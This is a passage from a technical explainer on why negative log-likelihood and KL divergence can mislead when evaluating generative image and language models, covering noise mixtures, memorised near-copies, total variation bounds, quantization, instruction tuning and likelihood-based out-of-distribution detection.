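Given part of a real image, the mixture soon behaves like the good model. Suppose g averages 3 bits per colour value on real images and uniform noise scores 8. The noise starts with an advantage of log₂ 99, or 6.6 bits, but each colour value favours g by about 5 bits. After five values, the odds in favour of g are over 300,000 to 1, and the mixture's predictions are practically those of g. It would therefore compress photographs well or fill in a missing corner, as Theis and colleagues point out, and fail only when generating an image from scratch. The NLL doesn't measure this failure because its contexts always come from real images.

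### Near-copies of training images

The opposite case is a model that stores its training images. To produce an image, it picks a stored one at random and adds Gaussian noise too faint to see. The output looks real, but the NLL on new images is very high.

Suppose colour values run from 0 to 256, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a new image differs from the nearest stored one by about 30 levels per colour value. The new image's NLL is then roughly 30²/2 + 1 = 451 nats, or 650 bits, per colour value, compared with 8 bits for a uniform guess. The copying model would score less than 2 bits per colour value on its training images.

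Looking at the output may not expose the copying. To check for it, developers often show each generated image next to the training image with the most similar pixel values. Theis and colleagues tested this check on 50,000 small photographs by shifting the frame of each one a few pixels. In one example, a two-pixel shift hardly changed the picture but made a different training image the closest match. A model that stored slightly shifted copies could therefore pass the check.

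Near-copies can also replace the noise in the mixture. A model that uses g for 1% of its images and near-copies for the rest scores at most 4.61 nats worse than g, and nearly all its output looks real. Mixing can therefore make any model's output look very bad or very good while worsening its score by at most 4.61 nats. Theis and colleagues conclude that likelihood and the appearance of samples are largely independent when the data have many dimensions.

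### What a small KL divergence guarantees

A model with zero KL divergence produces perfect samples, so a small enough KL divergence must rule out bad ones. To find out how small, we need a measure of how different two distributions' outputs are. The **total variation distance** is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The total variation distance between p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If 1% of real photographs are blurred and the distance is 0.1, at most 11% of the model's images are blurred. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same item.

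Two inequalities bound it in terms of the KL divergence in nats:

Pinsker: TV ≤ √(KL/2)

Bretagnolle–Huber: TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, e^(−KL) ≤ 1 − TV², follows from two bounds on B = Σ √(p(x) q(x)). Jensen's inequality gives B ≥ e^(−KL/2), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives B² ≤ Σ min(p, q) · Σ max(p, q) = (1 − TV)(1 + TV).

The KL divergence also limits how often the model can produce output that the source never could. If the model gives such output a total probability of w, only 1 − w remains for output the source can produce. The KL divergence is then at least −log(1 − w), so w ≤ 1 − e^(−KL).

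| KL (nats per item) | Largest possible share of impossible output | Pinsker bound on TV | Bretagnolle–Huber bound on TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 4.61 | 99% | No information | 0.995 |

The last row describes the mixture if g is perfect and the noise never looks like a real image. The mixture's actual distance from the source is 0.99. Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 1.52, which is useless because this distance cannot exceed 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound is almost exact.

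These bounds apply to the KL divergence of a whole item, and they guarantee little about output quality unless that divergence is well below one nat. For a 32×32 colour image, 0.1 nats per image is about 0.00005 bits per dimension. The best models of 8×8 images had an estimated KL divergence of about 4.2 nats per image, which by itself would allow 98.5% of their output to be noise. For text, even 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a thousand tokens.

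The bounds show only what is possible, and trained networks are not built to hide noise in this way. Theis and colleagues mention an experiment on small image patches in which models with better likelihoods also tended to fool human observers more often. However, all those models were trained by minimising the KL divergence, and the correlation might disappear for models trained in other ways.

### Using a detector to lower the loss

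The noise in the mixture is easy to detect, and any such detector can improve the model's likelihood. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, consider a test f that gives every item a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for items that look machine-made. The test's advantage a is its average on the model's output minus its average on real data. They use it to define a new model:

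q′(x) = q(x) · e^(−a f(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new model's loss on the same real data is at least a²/2 nats lower. To see why, note that the loss falls by −a · (average of f on real data) − log Z. Since log Z ≤ Z − 1 and e^(−r) ≤ 1 − r + r²/2 for r ≥ 0, log Z is at most a²/2 − a · (average of f on the model's output). The loss therefore falls by at least a · a − a²/2 = a²/2.

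For the mixture, let f be 1 for noise and 0 for real images, so that a = 0.99. The guaranteed improvement is 0.49 nats, and the actual improvement is 0.97. The share of noise in the output drops only from 99% to 97.4%, but the procedure can be repeated with the new model. After six rounds in total, about 40% of the output is noise, and the loss has fallen by 4.1 of the 4.61 nats.

Any fault that a test can detect therefore adds to the loss, but it may add very little. Since a cannot exceed 1, the guaranteed increase for one test is at most half a nat per item, which would be too small to notice in a per-pixel score.

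Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also prove a converse. If another model has a lower loss, one can build a test from the ratio of the two models' probabilities. When this ratio always lies between 1/C and C, the test's advantage is at least the difference in loss divided by 2 log C. This bound can be weak for images. With a difference of 10 nats and log C = 1,000, it guarantees an advantage of only 0.005.

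For text, they use a test that takes a real passage followed by one more token and classifies whether a model produced that token. If the test has an average advantage of b over N positions, it can be used to lower the loss by at least N·b²/2 nats, which is 5 nats for b = 0.1 and a thousand tokens. They argue that GANs, whose generators learn to fool a detector, never became popular for language because maximising likelihood reaches the same goal more directly. But like the NLL, their token test is applied only to continuations of real text, so it doesn't measure what a model writes after its own mistakes.

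The argument also assumes that the model can incorporate the test. Suppose we model people's ages as uniform between 0 and some maximum. Any maximum below the oldest person's age makes the loss infinite, so the best likelihood comes from a maximum of 119, the age of the oldest person when the paper appeared. One in six simulated people would then be at least 100 years old. A lower maximum would produce more realistic ages. The conflict between likelihood and realism disappears if the model can take other shapes, such as a curve that falls with age.

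### KL with the model first

Reversing the order of the distributions gives a measure with the opposite tolerance:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log [q(x) / p(x)]

The average now runs over what the model produces. Output that the source would almost never produce becomes very expensive, while failing to produce some of the source's items can be cheap. Compare the mixture with a model that produces only a hundredth of what the source does, measured by probability, but with the right relative frequencies within that part:

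| Model | KL, data first (nats) | KL, model first (nats) | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% noise, 1% perfect | 4.61 | Infinite | 0.99 |
| Perfect on 1% of the source, never produces the rest | Infinite | 4.61 | 0.99 |

Someone who wants a single attractive picture may not mind the second model. It would be useless for compressing pictures, because it gives most of them zero probability.

Theis and colleagues illustrate the usual trade-off by fitting one round Gaussian to data drawn from several separate Gaussians. Minimising the KL divergence with the data distribution as its first argument gives a wide Gaussian that covers all the data but puts much of its probability where there are no data. Minimising either of two other measures of distance gives a narrow Gaussian that fits one group of data well and ignores the rest. One of these, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is related to the objective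 used to train GANs, so a model trained that way may produce more plausible samples despite a worse likelihood.

We cannot report, alongside the NLL, the KL divergence with the model as the first argument, because calculating this divergence requires the true probability of each generated item.

### Separate scores for fidelity and variety

Even if we could calculate it, this divergence would combine two different faults. Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2024), in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models*, therefore use three scores, each of which is zero for a perfect model:

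- **Precision cross-entropy** is the average of −log p(x) over the model's output, minus the entropy of the data. It is high when the output is unrealistic.
- **Recall cross-entropy** is KL(p‖q), the usual divergence with data first. It is high when the model misses kinds of items that the source produces.
- **Recall entropy** is the entropy of the model's output minus that of the data. It is low when the output is too uniform.

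The KL divergence with the model first equals precision cross-entropy minus recall entropy. Fox and colleagues show the problem with this difference using a ten-dimensional Gaussian source with variance 1 in every direction. The last column adds the divergence with the data first, calculated from the standard formula for Gaussians. All values are in nats.

| Variance of the model | Precision cross-entropy | Recall entropy | KL, model first | KL, data first |
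|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −3.75 | −6.93 | 3.18 | 8.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 7.50 | 4.58 | 2.92 | 1.58 |

The model-first divergence is about the same for a model that is too narrow and one that is too wide, but their separate scores have opposite signs. The data-first divergence is five times as high for the narrow model as for the wide one.

For real images, Fox and colleagues pass each picture through a network that turns it into a list of features, then estimate the density around it from the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. In one test, they took generated images from a thousand ImageNet categories and removed a hundred categories at a time. Recall cross-entropy changed substantially, while the other two scores stayed roughly constant.

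In another test, increasing guidance, which makes each image more typical of its category and reduces variety, improved precision cross-entropy. Recall entropy showed the loss of variety, but recall cross-entropy changed only slightly. This is odd for an estimate of KL(p‖q), which rises steeply in the Gaussian example when the model is too narrow. Distances between neighbours may be too crude to estimate it well, and the scores describe the features rather than the pixels, so they are more useful for comparing models than as measurements in nats.

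A language model's temperature involves a similar trade-off. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) measured 14 models on a mixture of books, web pages, code and papers, at temperatures of 0.7, 1 and 1.3. The NLL was lowest at 1 for every model. The developers of Hunyuan-7B recommend 0.7 for writing text, but its NLL was 3.34 bits per token at that setting, compared with 3.00 at 1. The recommended setting shifts probability towards the model's most probable tokens, which raises the NLL when real text contains the others.

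### Errors that disappear in an average

In a long text, the average loss per token can hide even a mistake that the model is certain to make. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for copying a string of 0s and 1s. The theorem covers Transformers with most of the position encodings in common use, and assumes that the model always outputs its most probable symbol.

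Suppose the model correctly copies every initial stretch of some infinite string, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. Then for any ε > 0 and every sufficiently large length N, there is a string of N bits that the model copies incorrectly, even though its average NLL on that string is below

−log(1 − γ) + ε

If the model is certain of every bit of the infinite string, γ is zero and the average loss on the wrongly copied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

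The proof uses an earlier result that, in such Transformers, changing a small enough fraction of a long input hardly changes the output probabilities. If you flip one bit in a long string that the model copies correctly, the model still outputs the original string, so it gets the flipped bit wrong. Veličković and colleagues assume that numerical safeguards keep every probability above some minimum, so the mistake adds a limited number of nats to the negative log-likelihood, and its effect on the average shrinks as the string grows.

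They tested the prediction on a small Transformer trained for copying and on Google's Gemma 3 4B, using strings of 0s, some of which ended in a 1. As the strings grew, the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed, while the average losses on the two kinds of string came closer together. The results for Gemma were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

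Summing the NLL instead of averaging it makes the mistake visible again. If the model gives the flipped bit a probability of one in a million, that bit adds 13.8 nats to the total but only 0.0014 nats to the average over 10,000 bits. If the total for a string is below log 2, or 0.69 nats, every correct bit must have a probability above 1/2, so the model copies the string correctly.

The theorem also concerns specially chosen strings, whereas the KL divergence is an average over the source. If the source almost never produces the difficult strings, they should have little effect on the score. If it produces all strings of N bits equally often, most strings are difficult. For every long string that the model copies correctly and with some confidence, it also outputs that string when given any of the N strings that differ from it by one bit. It can therefore copy at most one string in N + 1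 correctly and with some confidence, and the loss on nearly every other string is about 0.69 nats or more.

The original fully determines the correct copy, so the copy's entropy is zero and the model's KL divergence is at least about 0.69 nats per string. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust per-token averages, but it does not describe a model that usually fails even though its KL divergence over the whole string is near zero.

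### Confidence and accuracy

Veličković and colleagues also ask when a more accurate model has a worse score. They consider a question with two possible answers and a model that always gives its preferred answer a probability of 1 − γ. If it is right with frequency A, its expected loss is

L = −A log(1 − γ) − (1 − A) log γ

A model that is right 85% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 85% has a loss of 0.423 nats. A second model that is right 90% of the time but gives its answers a probability of 99% has a higher loss, 0.470 nats. At that confidence, the second model would have to be right 91% of the time to match the first model's loss.

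Greater confidence can also lower the loss even when accuracy falls. A model that is right 90% of the time but assigns its predictions only 60% probability has a loss of 0.551 nats. If its accuracy fell to 80% and the assigned probability rose to 80%, the loss would fall to 0.500 nats.

These reversals come from calibration error. The model that is right 90% of the time but states 99% makes the same error as Model B of the two-state chain, and it would have a clearly lower loss than its competitor if a developer corrected its stated probability. Without that correction, anyone who needs probabilities has reason to prefer the model with the lower loss, but someone who only needs the answers does not.

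Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The training strings had up to 16 bits, and they saved the model every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of similar length, lower loss went with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, so versions with higher loss tended to be more accurate. The most accurate version on these long strings had one of the highest losses and was also among the most confident.

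The longer strings came from a different source than the training data. The identity still holds for them, and the confident versions did have a higher KL divergence from the correct answers. But choosing a model by its loss on unfamiliar data can mean choosing a less accurate one.

### Rare words in compressed models

A model can also lose an ability that contributes very little to its average loss. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) studied language models after quantization, which compresses a model by storing each of its numbers with fewer bits. They asked the models to define 429 rare words and use each one in sentences. The strongest compression they tested reduced the usual 16 bits per number to about 2.6.

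At this level, the model Granite-4.0-H-1B gave 43.6% fewer correct definitions than before compression, but included the requested words in its sentences almost as often. It no longer identified "dirge" as an English word, yet used it in a sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe". Correct definitions of common words fell by only 12%, which could have been chance.

Singh and colleagues also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text for nine sets of compressed models, including these:

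| Model | Rise in perplexity | Rise in loss (nats per token) | Definitions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7% | 0.37 | 3.6% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 47.6% | 0.39 | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one of two versions | 93.7% | 0.66 | 43.6% |

The text is the same before and after compression, so the whole rise in loss is a rise in KL divergence. Across the nine sets, the rise in perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the share of definitions lost, and one broken model was easy to spot because its perplexity went from 9 to 21,797. But perplexity did not show how many definitions a model had lost.

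A typical word on the list occurs about once in 4.6 million words of English. Even if a model's loss rose by 10 nats on every occurrence of all 429 words, its average loss would rise by only about 0.001 nats per word. Most of the measured rise must therefore have come from poorer predictions of ordinary text, which accompanied the loss of rare words much more in some models than in others.

### Tuning a language model into an assistant

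Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it further on good answers and on ratings of its own answers. This usually raises its NLL on web text. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) measured the effect on about 80 million words from web pages, books, papers, code and Wikipedia. Perplexity per word rose from 9.86 to 13.91 for Llama-2-7B and from 9.80 to 12.76 for OLMo-2-7B, which means their NLL rose by 0.34 and 0.26 nats per word. The untuned Llama-2 model with 13 billion parameters had an NLL only 0.12 nats per word lower than the untuned 7-billion-parameter model.

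All of this increase is KL divergence, but the models are no longer meant to match web text. Suppose that on web pages a question is followed by an answer 30% of the time and by something else, such as another question or an advertisement, the rest of the time. A perfect model of the web would give an answer a probability of 30% and have a loss of 0.61 nats on this choice. An assistant should nearly always answer. If it gives an answer a probability of 97%, its loss on the same choice on web pages is 2.46 nats. The extra 1.85 nats are its KL divergence from the web distribution.

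An assistant that perfectly matched the distribution of ideal responses would still have excess loss of this kind on web text, just as a perfect model of YFCC100M would on ImageNet pictures.

A fairer test would use good responses to real requests, but an assistant that always gave the same excellent answer to a question would still score badly on every other excellent answer. Users might not mind, because they usually need only one answer.

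Tjuatja and Neubig also looked for types of words and contexts where one model clearly predicted better than the other. They found 26 between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, and the chat version was better in 17 of them, although it predicted worse on average. The tuned models were better at conversational phrases and common expressions. The count does not show how much text each difference affects, and they did not test how well the models answered questions.

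Yuan and colleagues found that newer tuning methods tend to raise the loss on plain text more than older ones do. Their scores for Seed-OSS-36B imply that its loss rose from 2.61 to 3.20 bits per token after tuning. Including instruction examples in the model's original training data had made almost no difference.

A higher loss on web text can be harmful, because some requests require a model to reproduce a distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares models' random choices with the probabilities they were asked to use. For OLMo-2, the total variation distance from those probabilities was 0.24 before tuning. It rose to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.44 after training with automatically checked rewards. Tuning also increased the average distance for Llama,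 Mistral and Qwen models in a wider comparison, but the untuned versions were unreliable too and failed both tests with five options.

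## Image models that give unfamiliar data higher likelihood

With image models, a high NLL is often an unreliable sign of out-of-distribution data, meaning items from a source other than the one the model was trained on. Unfamiliar pictures sometimes get a lower NLL than new pictures from the training source. Researchers have proposed using NLL to detect out-of-distribution data since at least 1994. For instance, a program that labels photographs of animals and vehicles could refuse to label any picture with an unusually high NLL.

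### House numbers under a model of photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks, and tested it on SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. They also trained Glow on FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and tested it on MNIST (handwritten digits).

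| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

Under the CIFAR-10 model, images of house numbers scored 1.075 bits per dimension better than new CIFAR-10 photographs, or about 3,300 bits per image across 3,072 colour values. Under the clothing model, digits scored about 880 bits per image better than clothing. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few odd pictures did not cause these gaps.

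A VAE and a PixelCNN, which predicts colour values one at a time, also gave the house numbers higher likelihood. The PixelCNN assigns probabilities to whole-number colour values, so continuous densities don't explain the problem. Averaging five Glow models didn't help, and the house numbers had higher likelihood throughout training.

A Glow model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, as one would expect, so the effect occurs in only one direction. The CIFAR-10 model gives the simplest images the highest likelihood, with images of a single colour scoring as low as 0.589 bits per dimension. Samples from that model, however, look like neither house numbers nor single-colour images.

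Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to the spread of the pixel values. The house-number images in SVHN have similar average colours to the images in CIFAR-10, but their variance is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. If the log-density curves downwards from a peak near the shared average, data that stay closer to the average get higher likelihoods. This account predicts that moving pixel values towards mid-grey will raise the likelihoods of both datasets, and the researchers confirmed that it does. The explanation is partial, because their calculation approximates the log-density by a quadratic and covers only a restricted kind of flow.

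### The entropy of the new data

In *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) explain the effect by applying the identity to each data set separately, as with Henighan and colleagues' web-image models on ImageNet. If p is the training source, r the new source and q the model, the expected negative log-likelihood is H(p) + KL(p‖q) on familiar data and H(r) + KL(r‖q) on new data. It is lower on the new data whenever their entropy is lower by more than their KL divergence is higher.

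Suppose a model has perfectly learned Shannon's four-letter source, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The table shows its expected score on that source and on three others.

| Source of the test data | Entropy (bits) | KL to the model (bits) | Expected NLL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's source | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Always A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always D | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All four letters equally often | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

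The source that always emits A has a lower expected negative log-likelihood than the training source, although the model is perfect and its KL divergence from the new source is one bit. Low entropy isn't enough to produce a low score, since the source that always emits D also has zero entropy and scores worst. A low score also doesn't mean that the model would often produce such data. A string of 100 As is the most probable string of its length under the model, but its probability is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

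For the real images, we can only bound the entropy and KL divergence. The model trained on house numbers scored 2.057 bits per dimension on them, so their entropy is at most 2.057. The CIFAR-10 model scored 2.389 on the same kind of images, so its KL divergence there is at least 2.389 − 2.057 = 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model also has a large KL divergence on CIFAR-10 images, where it scored 3.464. If the best recent CIFAR-10 score, 2.35, is a valid upper bound on their entropy, at least 1.11 of those 3.464 bits per dimension are KL divergence.

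The gap of 1.075 bits could therefore come from a difference in entropy, a difference in KL divergence or both. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem infer from CIFAR-10's greater visual complexity that it has the higher entropy, and they leave measuring the two terms to later work. Their inference is plausible, but samples alone cannot prove it because of McAllester and Stratos's limit on lower bounds.

### Subtracting a second score

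If entropy is the problem, a second model can remove it. Let m be a reference model, and subtract its NLL from that of q on the same image. On average this gives

E_r[−log q(x) + log m(x)] = KL(r‖q) − KL(r‖m)

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The entropy of the new data cancels for the same reason it does when someone compares two models on the same test set.

The corrected score can still mislead, because cancelling the entropy leaves the reference model's KL divergence. In the four-letter example, a reference that gives every letter a probability of 1/4 produces a corrected score of −0.25 bits for Shannon's source and 1 − 2 = −1 bit for the source that always emits A. The As still look more familiar than the training data because the reference is a much worse model of the As than of Shannon's source. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem say that the ratio should work if the reference fits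 the new data about as well as it fits the training data, or better.

A file compressor is a convenient reference because it stores simple data of any kind in few bits. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) first showed how closely a model's likelihood follows an image's complexity. They averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. The likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model rose at every step. Across 12 image collections, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed file size was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10.

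They then defined the score

S(x) = −log₂ q(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the length of the compressed file and both terms are in bits per dimension. A high score marks an image as unfamiliar. Since a code of length L(x) corresponds to a probability of about 2^(−L(x)), this is a likelihood ratio with the compressor as the reference. Suppose a compressor stores a typical string of 100 letters from Shannon's source in 190 bits and a string of 100 As in 20. The corrected scores are then 175 − 190 = −15 and 100 − 20 = 80, and the As stand out.

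Researchers usually report detection results as an AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, Serrà and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 on house numbers and from 0.001 to 1.000 on handwritten digits.

Their method helped much less with images about as complex as those in CIFAR-10. With a PixelCNN++ model, the AUROC for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other categories, rose only from 0.526 to 0.535. For TinyImageNet, which has more varied photographs, it fell from 0.642 to 0.589. Glow reached 0.736 on CIFAR-100, but part of that score probably reflects overfitting, because the comparison was with CIFAR-10 training images, and even new CIFAR-10 images scored 0.618.

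Subtracting the compressed length can also make a working detector fail. For a VAE trained on images of clothing, *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports an AUROC of 1.000 on random noise with plain likelihood and 0.490 after the subtraction. Noise has a very high NLL, but it also has a large compressed length, so the two cancel.

### Scores that are too good

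Another remedy is to treat a surprisingly low NLL as suspicious too. Strings of 100 letters from Shannon's source have an average NLL of 175 bits, with a standard deviation of 8.3. A string of 100 As has an NLL of 100 bits, about nine standard deviations below the average. The strings with an NLL close to the average form the **typical set**. Nearly all the source's output lies in this set, even though the string of As, the most probable string, does not.

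A Gaussian in many dimensions also gives higher likelihood to some points that are unlike its samples. Its density is highest at the centre, but with 3,072 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, nearly all samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 units from the centre. The log-density at that distance is about 1,536 nats lower than at the centre.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test for batches of M images. They average the NLL over the batch and measure how far that average is from the training average, in either direction. They set the threshold by drawing many batches from held-out familiar images and measuring how far their averages deviate by chance.

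With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house numbers and 100% of batches of ten, while flagging 1% of familiar batches. It failed when the familiar and unfamiliar images had nearly the same average score. With Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the scores of CIFAR-10 photographs overlapped so closely with those of faces that no threshold could separate them, even with batches of 200. The failure also depends on the model, since a PixelCNN trained on clothing had the same problem with pictures of printed letters, but a VAE detected 99% of those in batches of two.

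The four-letter example shows why no refinement of such a test can fix this. Suppose a new source emits A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and never emits D. The model gives C and D the same probability, so the new source produces the same distribution of scores as the old one. Its entropy is 0.25 bits lower and its KL divergence is 0.25 bits higher, so their sum is unchanged.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that for practically any score of a single item, some different source produces the same distribution of scores as the training source. A detector can therefore work well only against particular kinds of unfamiliar data, and its designer has to say which kinds matter.

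They also consider the typical set an arbitrary boundary. Replacing one typical string with the string of 100 As gives a set of the same size with slightly more total probability, because the string of As is more probable than the one it replaces. Judged by the new set, the removed string would be the outlier.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, compared these corrections using the same type of flow. The ratio method in the table uses a reference model trained on randomly altered versions of the training images. The typicality test scores images one at a time. All figures are AUROCs.

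| Training images → unfamiliar images | Plain likelihood | Minus compressed length | Typicality | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.851 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.949 | 0.446 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.363 | 0.702 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| MNIST → FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.969 | 0.087 |

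Each correction helps the CIFAR-10 model detect house numbers as unfamiliar but does worse than plain likelihood on some other pair of datasets. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Resultant* and argue that researchers should test every new detector on the pairs that plain likelihood already handles well. Papers that report only the well-known failures of plain likelihood make the corrections look more reliable than they are.

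### The objection from model error

Under the entropy explanation, even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 could give house numbers higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and colleagues object that this explanation is incomplete. CIFAR-10 consists of animals and vehicles, and it seems very unlikely that its source could produce a house number. If it can't, a perfect model gives every house number zero probability. The KL divergence from the house numbers to the model is then infinite, and so is the expected negative log-likelihood, however low the entropy of the house numbers. Glow's finite score of 2.389 bits per dimension on house numbers therefore shows that it gives them probability that a perfect model would not.

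They acknowledge that the premise can't be tested, but it is hard to doubt for these collections. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept the argument and say that poor model fit may be part of the cause.

A model can give unfamiliar data higher likelihood even when it fits its source closely. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a source of a million equally likely items and 10,000 unfamiliar items that it never produces. A model spreads 99% of its probability evenly over the familiar items and 1% evenly over the unfamiliar ones. Each unfamiliar item then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than the 0.99 in a million of each familiar item. The model's KL divergence is only about 0.01 nats. With 100 unfamiliar items, moving 0.01% of the probability would give each of them the same one in a million, and the divergence would be about 0.0001 nats.

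We can estimate the total probability the model gives to house numbers in a similar way. If all the house numbers are about equally likely in SVHN, there are about 2^H of them, where H is their entropy in bits per image. If the model also gives each about the same probability, their total probability is 2^(H − score), which by the identity is 2^(−KL). The KL divergence is at least 1,020 bits, so the total is at most 2^(−1,020). This is why the model never generates a house number, and why this misplaced probability adds practically nothing to the CIFAR-10 score. The 1.11 bits per dimension of error on CIFAR-10 must come from elsewhere, and a developer could remove all of it without making house numbers any less probable.

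Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ with an extra penalty that lowered the probability of chosen unfamiliar images, and its likelihood on familiar images stayed high. Models without the fault evidently exist, but ordinary training does almost nothing to favor them.

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) reply that poor fit does not explain why their flow, trained on images of clothing, gave notably lower likelihoods to its own generated images than to handwritten digits. A model fits its own output perfectly, so it can give unfamiliar images higher likelihoods even when it exactly matches the source of the familiar ones.

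This reply shows that the effect can occur without misfit, but not that the model in the original case was free of error. A flow gives every possible image some density, so its distribution includes handwritten digits, which the distribution that produced the clothing images presumably does not. This misfit explains why the digits have any probability under the model. Because their entropy is low, each digit image can have a high density even though the digits together have little probability.

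In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), Wang, Dai and colleagues had earlier used a different test on the same kind of model. The test applies a transformation that turns familiar images into noise, then checks whether the result looks like random noise. They took the test's success as a sign that the model itself may be sound. Zhang and colleagues respond that such tests may succeed because they compensate for a particular error in the model.

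A better fit does not guarantee better detection of unfamiliar images. Zhang and colleagues used a trained Glow model as the source, so that they knew the true densities, and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its images. On new images from the source, the true model had an NLL of 3.45 bits per dimension and the copy had 3.67, so the copy's KL divergence was 0.22 bits per dimension, or about 680 bits per image. Yet the copy detected celebrity faces slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against the true model's 0.96, because its errors raised the NLL of the faces more than that of the source's images.

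### Density and volume

Kamkari and colleagues explain geometrically how a region can have high density but almost no probability. A region's probability is roughly its density times its volume, so if the region is thin enough, the model may hardly ever generate samples from it even when its density is enormous.

They illustrate this with a three-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians. The familiar Gaussian is shaped like a pancake, with width σ in two directions and a tiny thickness ε in the third. The unfamiliar Gaussian is shaped like a needle, with width σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and the model samples from it with small probability δ. The density at the centre of the needle is higher than at the centre of the pancake whenever ε is less than about σδ. If σ is 1, δ is 0.001 and ε is 0.0001, the needle's density is about ten times the pancake's, but only one sample in a thousand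 comes from the needle.

An image's **local intrinsic dimension** is the number of directions in which the model's density stays spread out around that image. It is 2 for the pancake and 1 for the needle. This explains why unfamiliar images get higher likelihood when they are simpler than the training images, but not when they are more complex. A model can give simple images a high density and still rarely generate them, because they vary in few directions. Complex images vary in many, so a model that gave them all a high density would have to generate them often.

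The account resembles the entropy explanation but uses dimension instead of entropy to measure simplicity. Dimension is easier to compare because data confined to a lower-dimensional surface have a differential entropy of minus infinity. The account doesn't explain why the density that the model places away from its training data falls on house numbers in particular. To explain that, Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier findings that flows mostly learn the relations between neighbouring pixels, which are similar in most photographs.

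Their detector flags an image if its likelihood is low or if its local intrinsic dimension is low. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the directions in which a small change to the noise input noticeably changes the image. These are some of their AUROCs:

| Training images → unfamiliar images | Flow, likelihood only | Flow, likelihood and dimension | Diffusion model, likelihood only | Diffusion model, likelihood and dimension |
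|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

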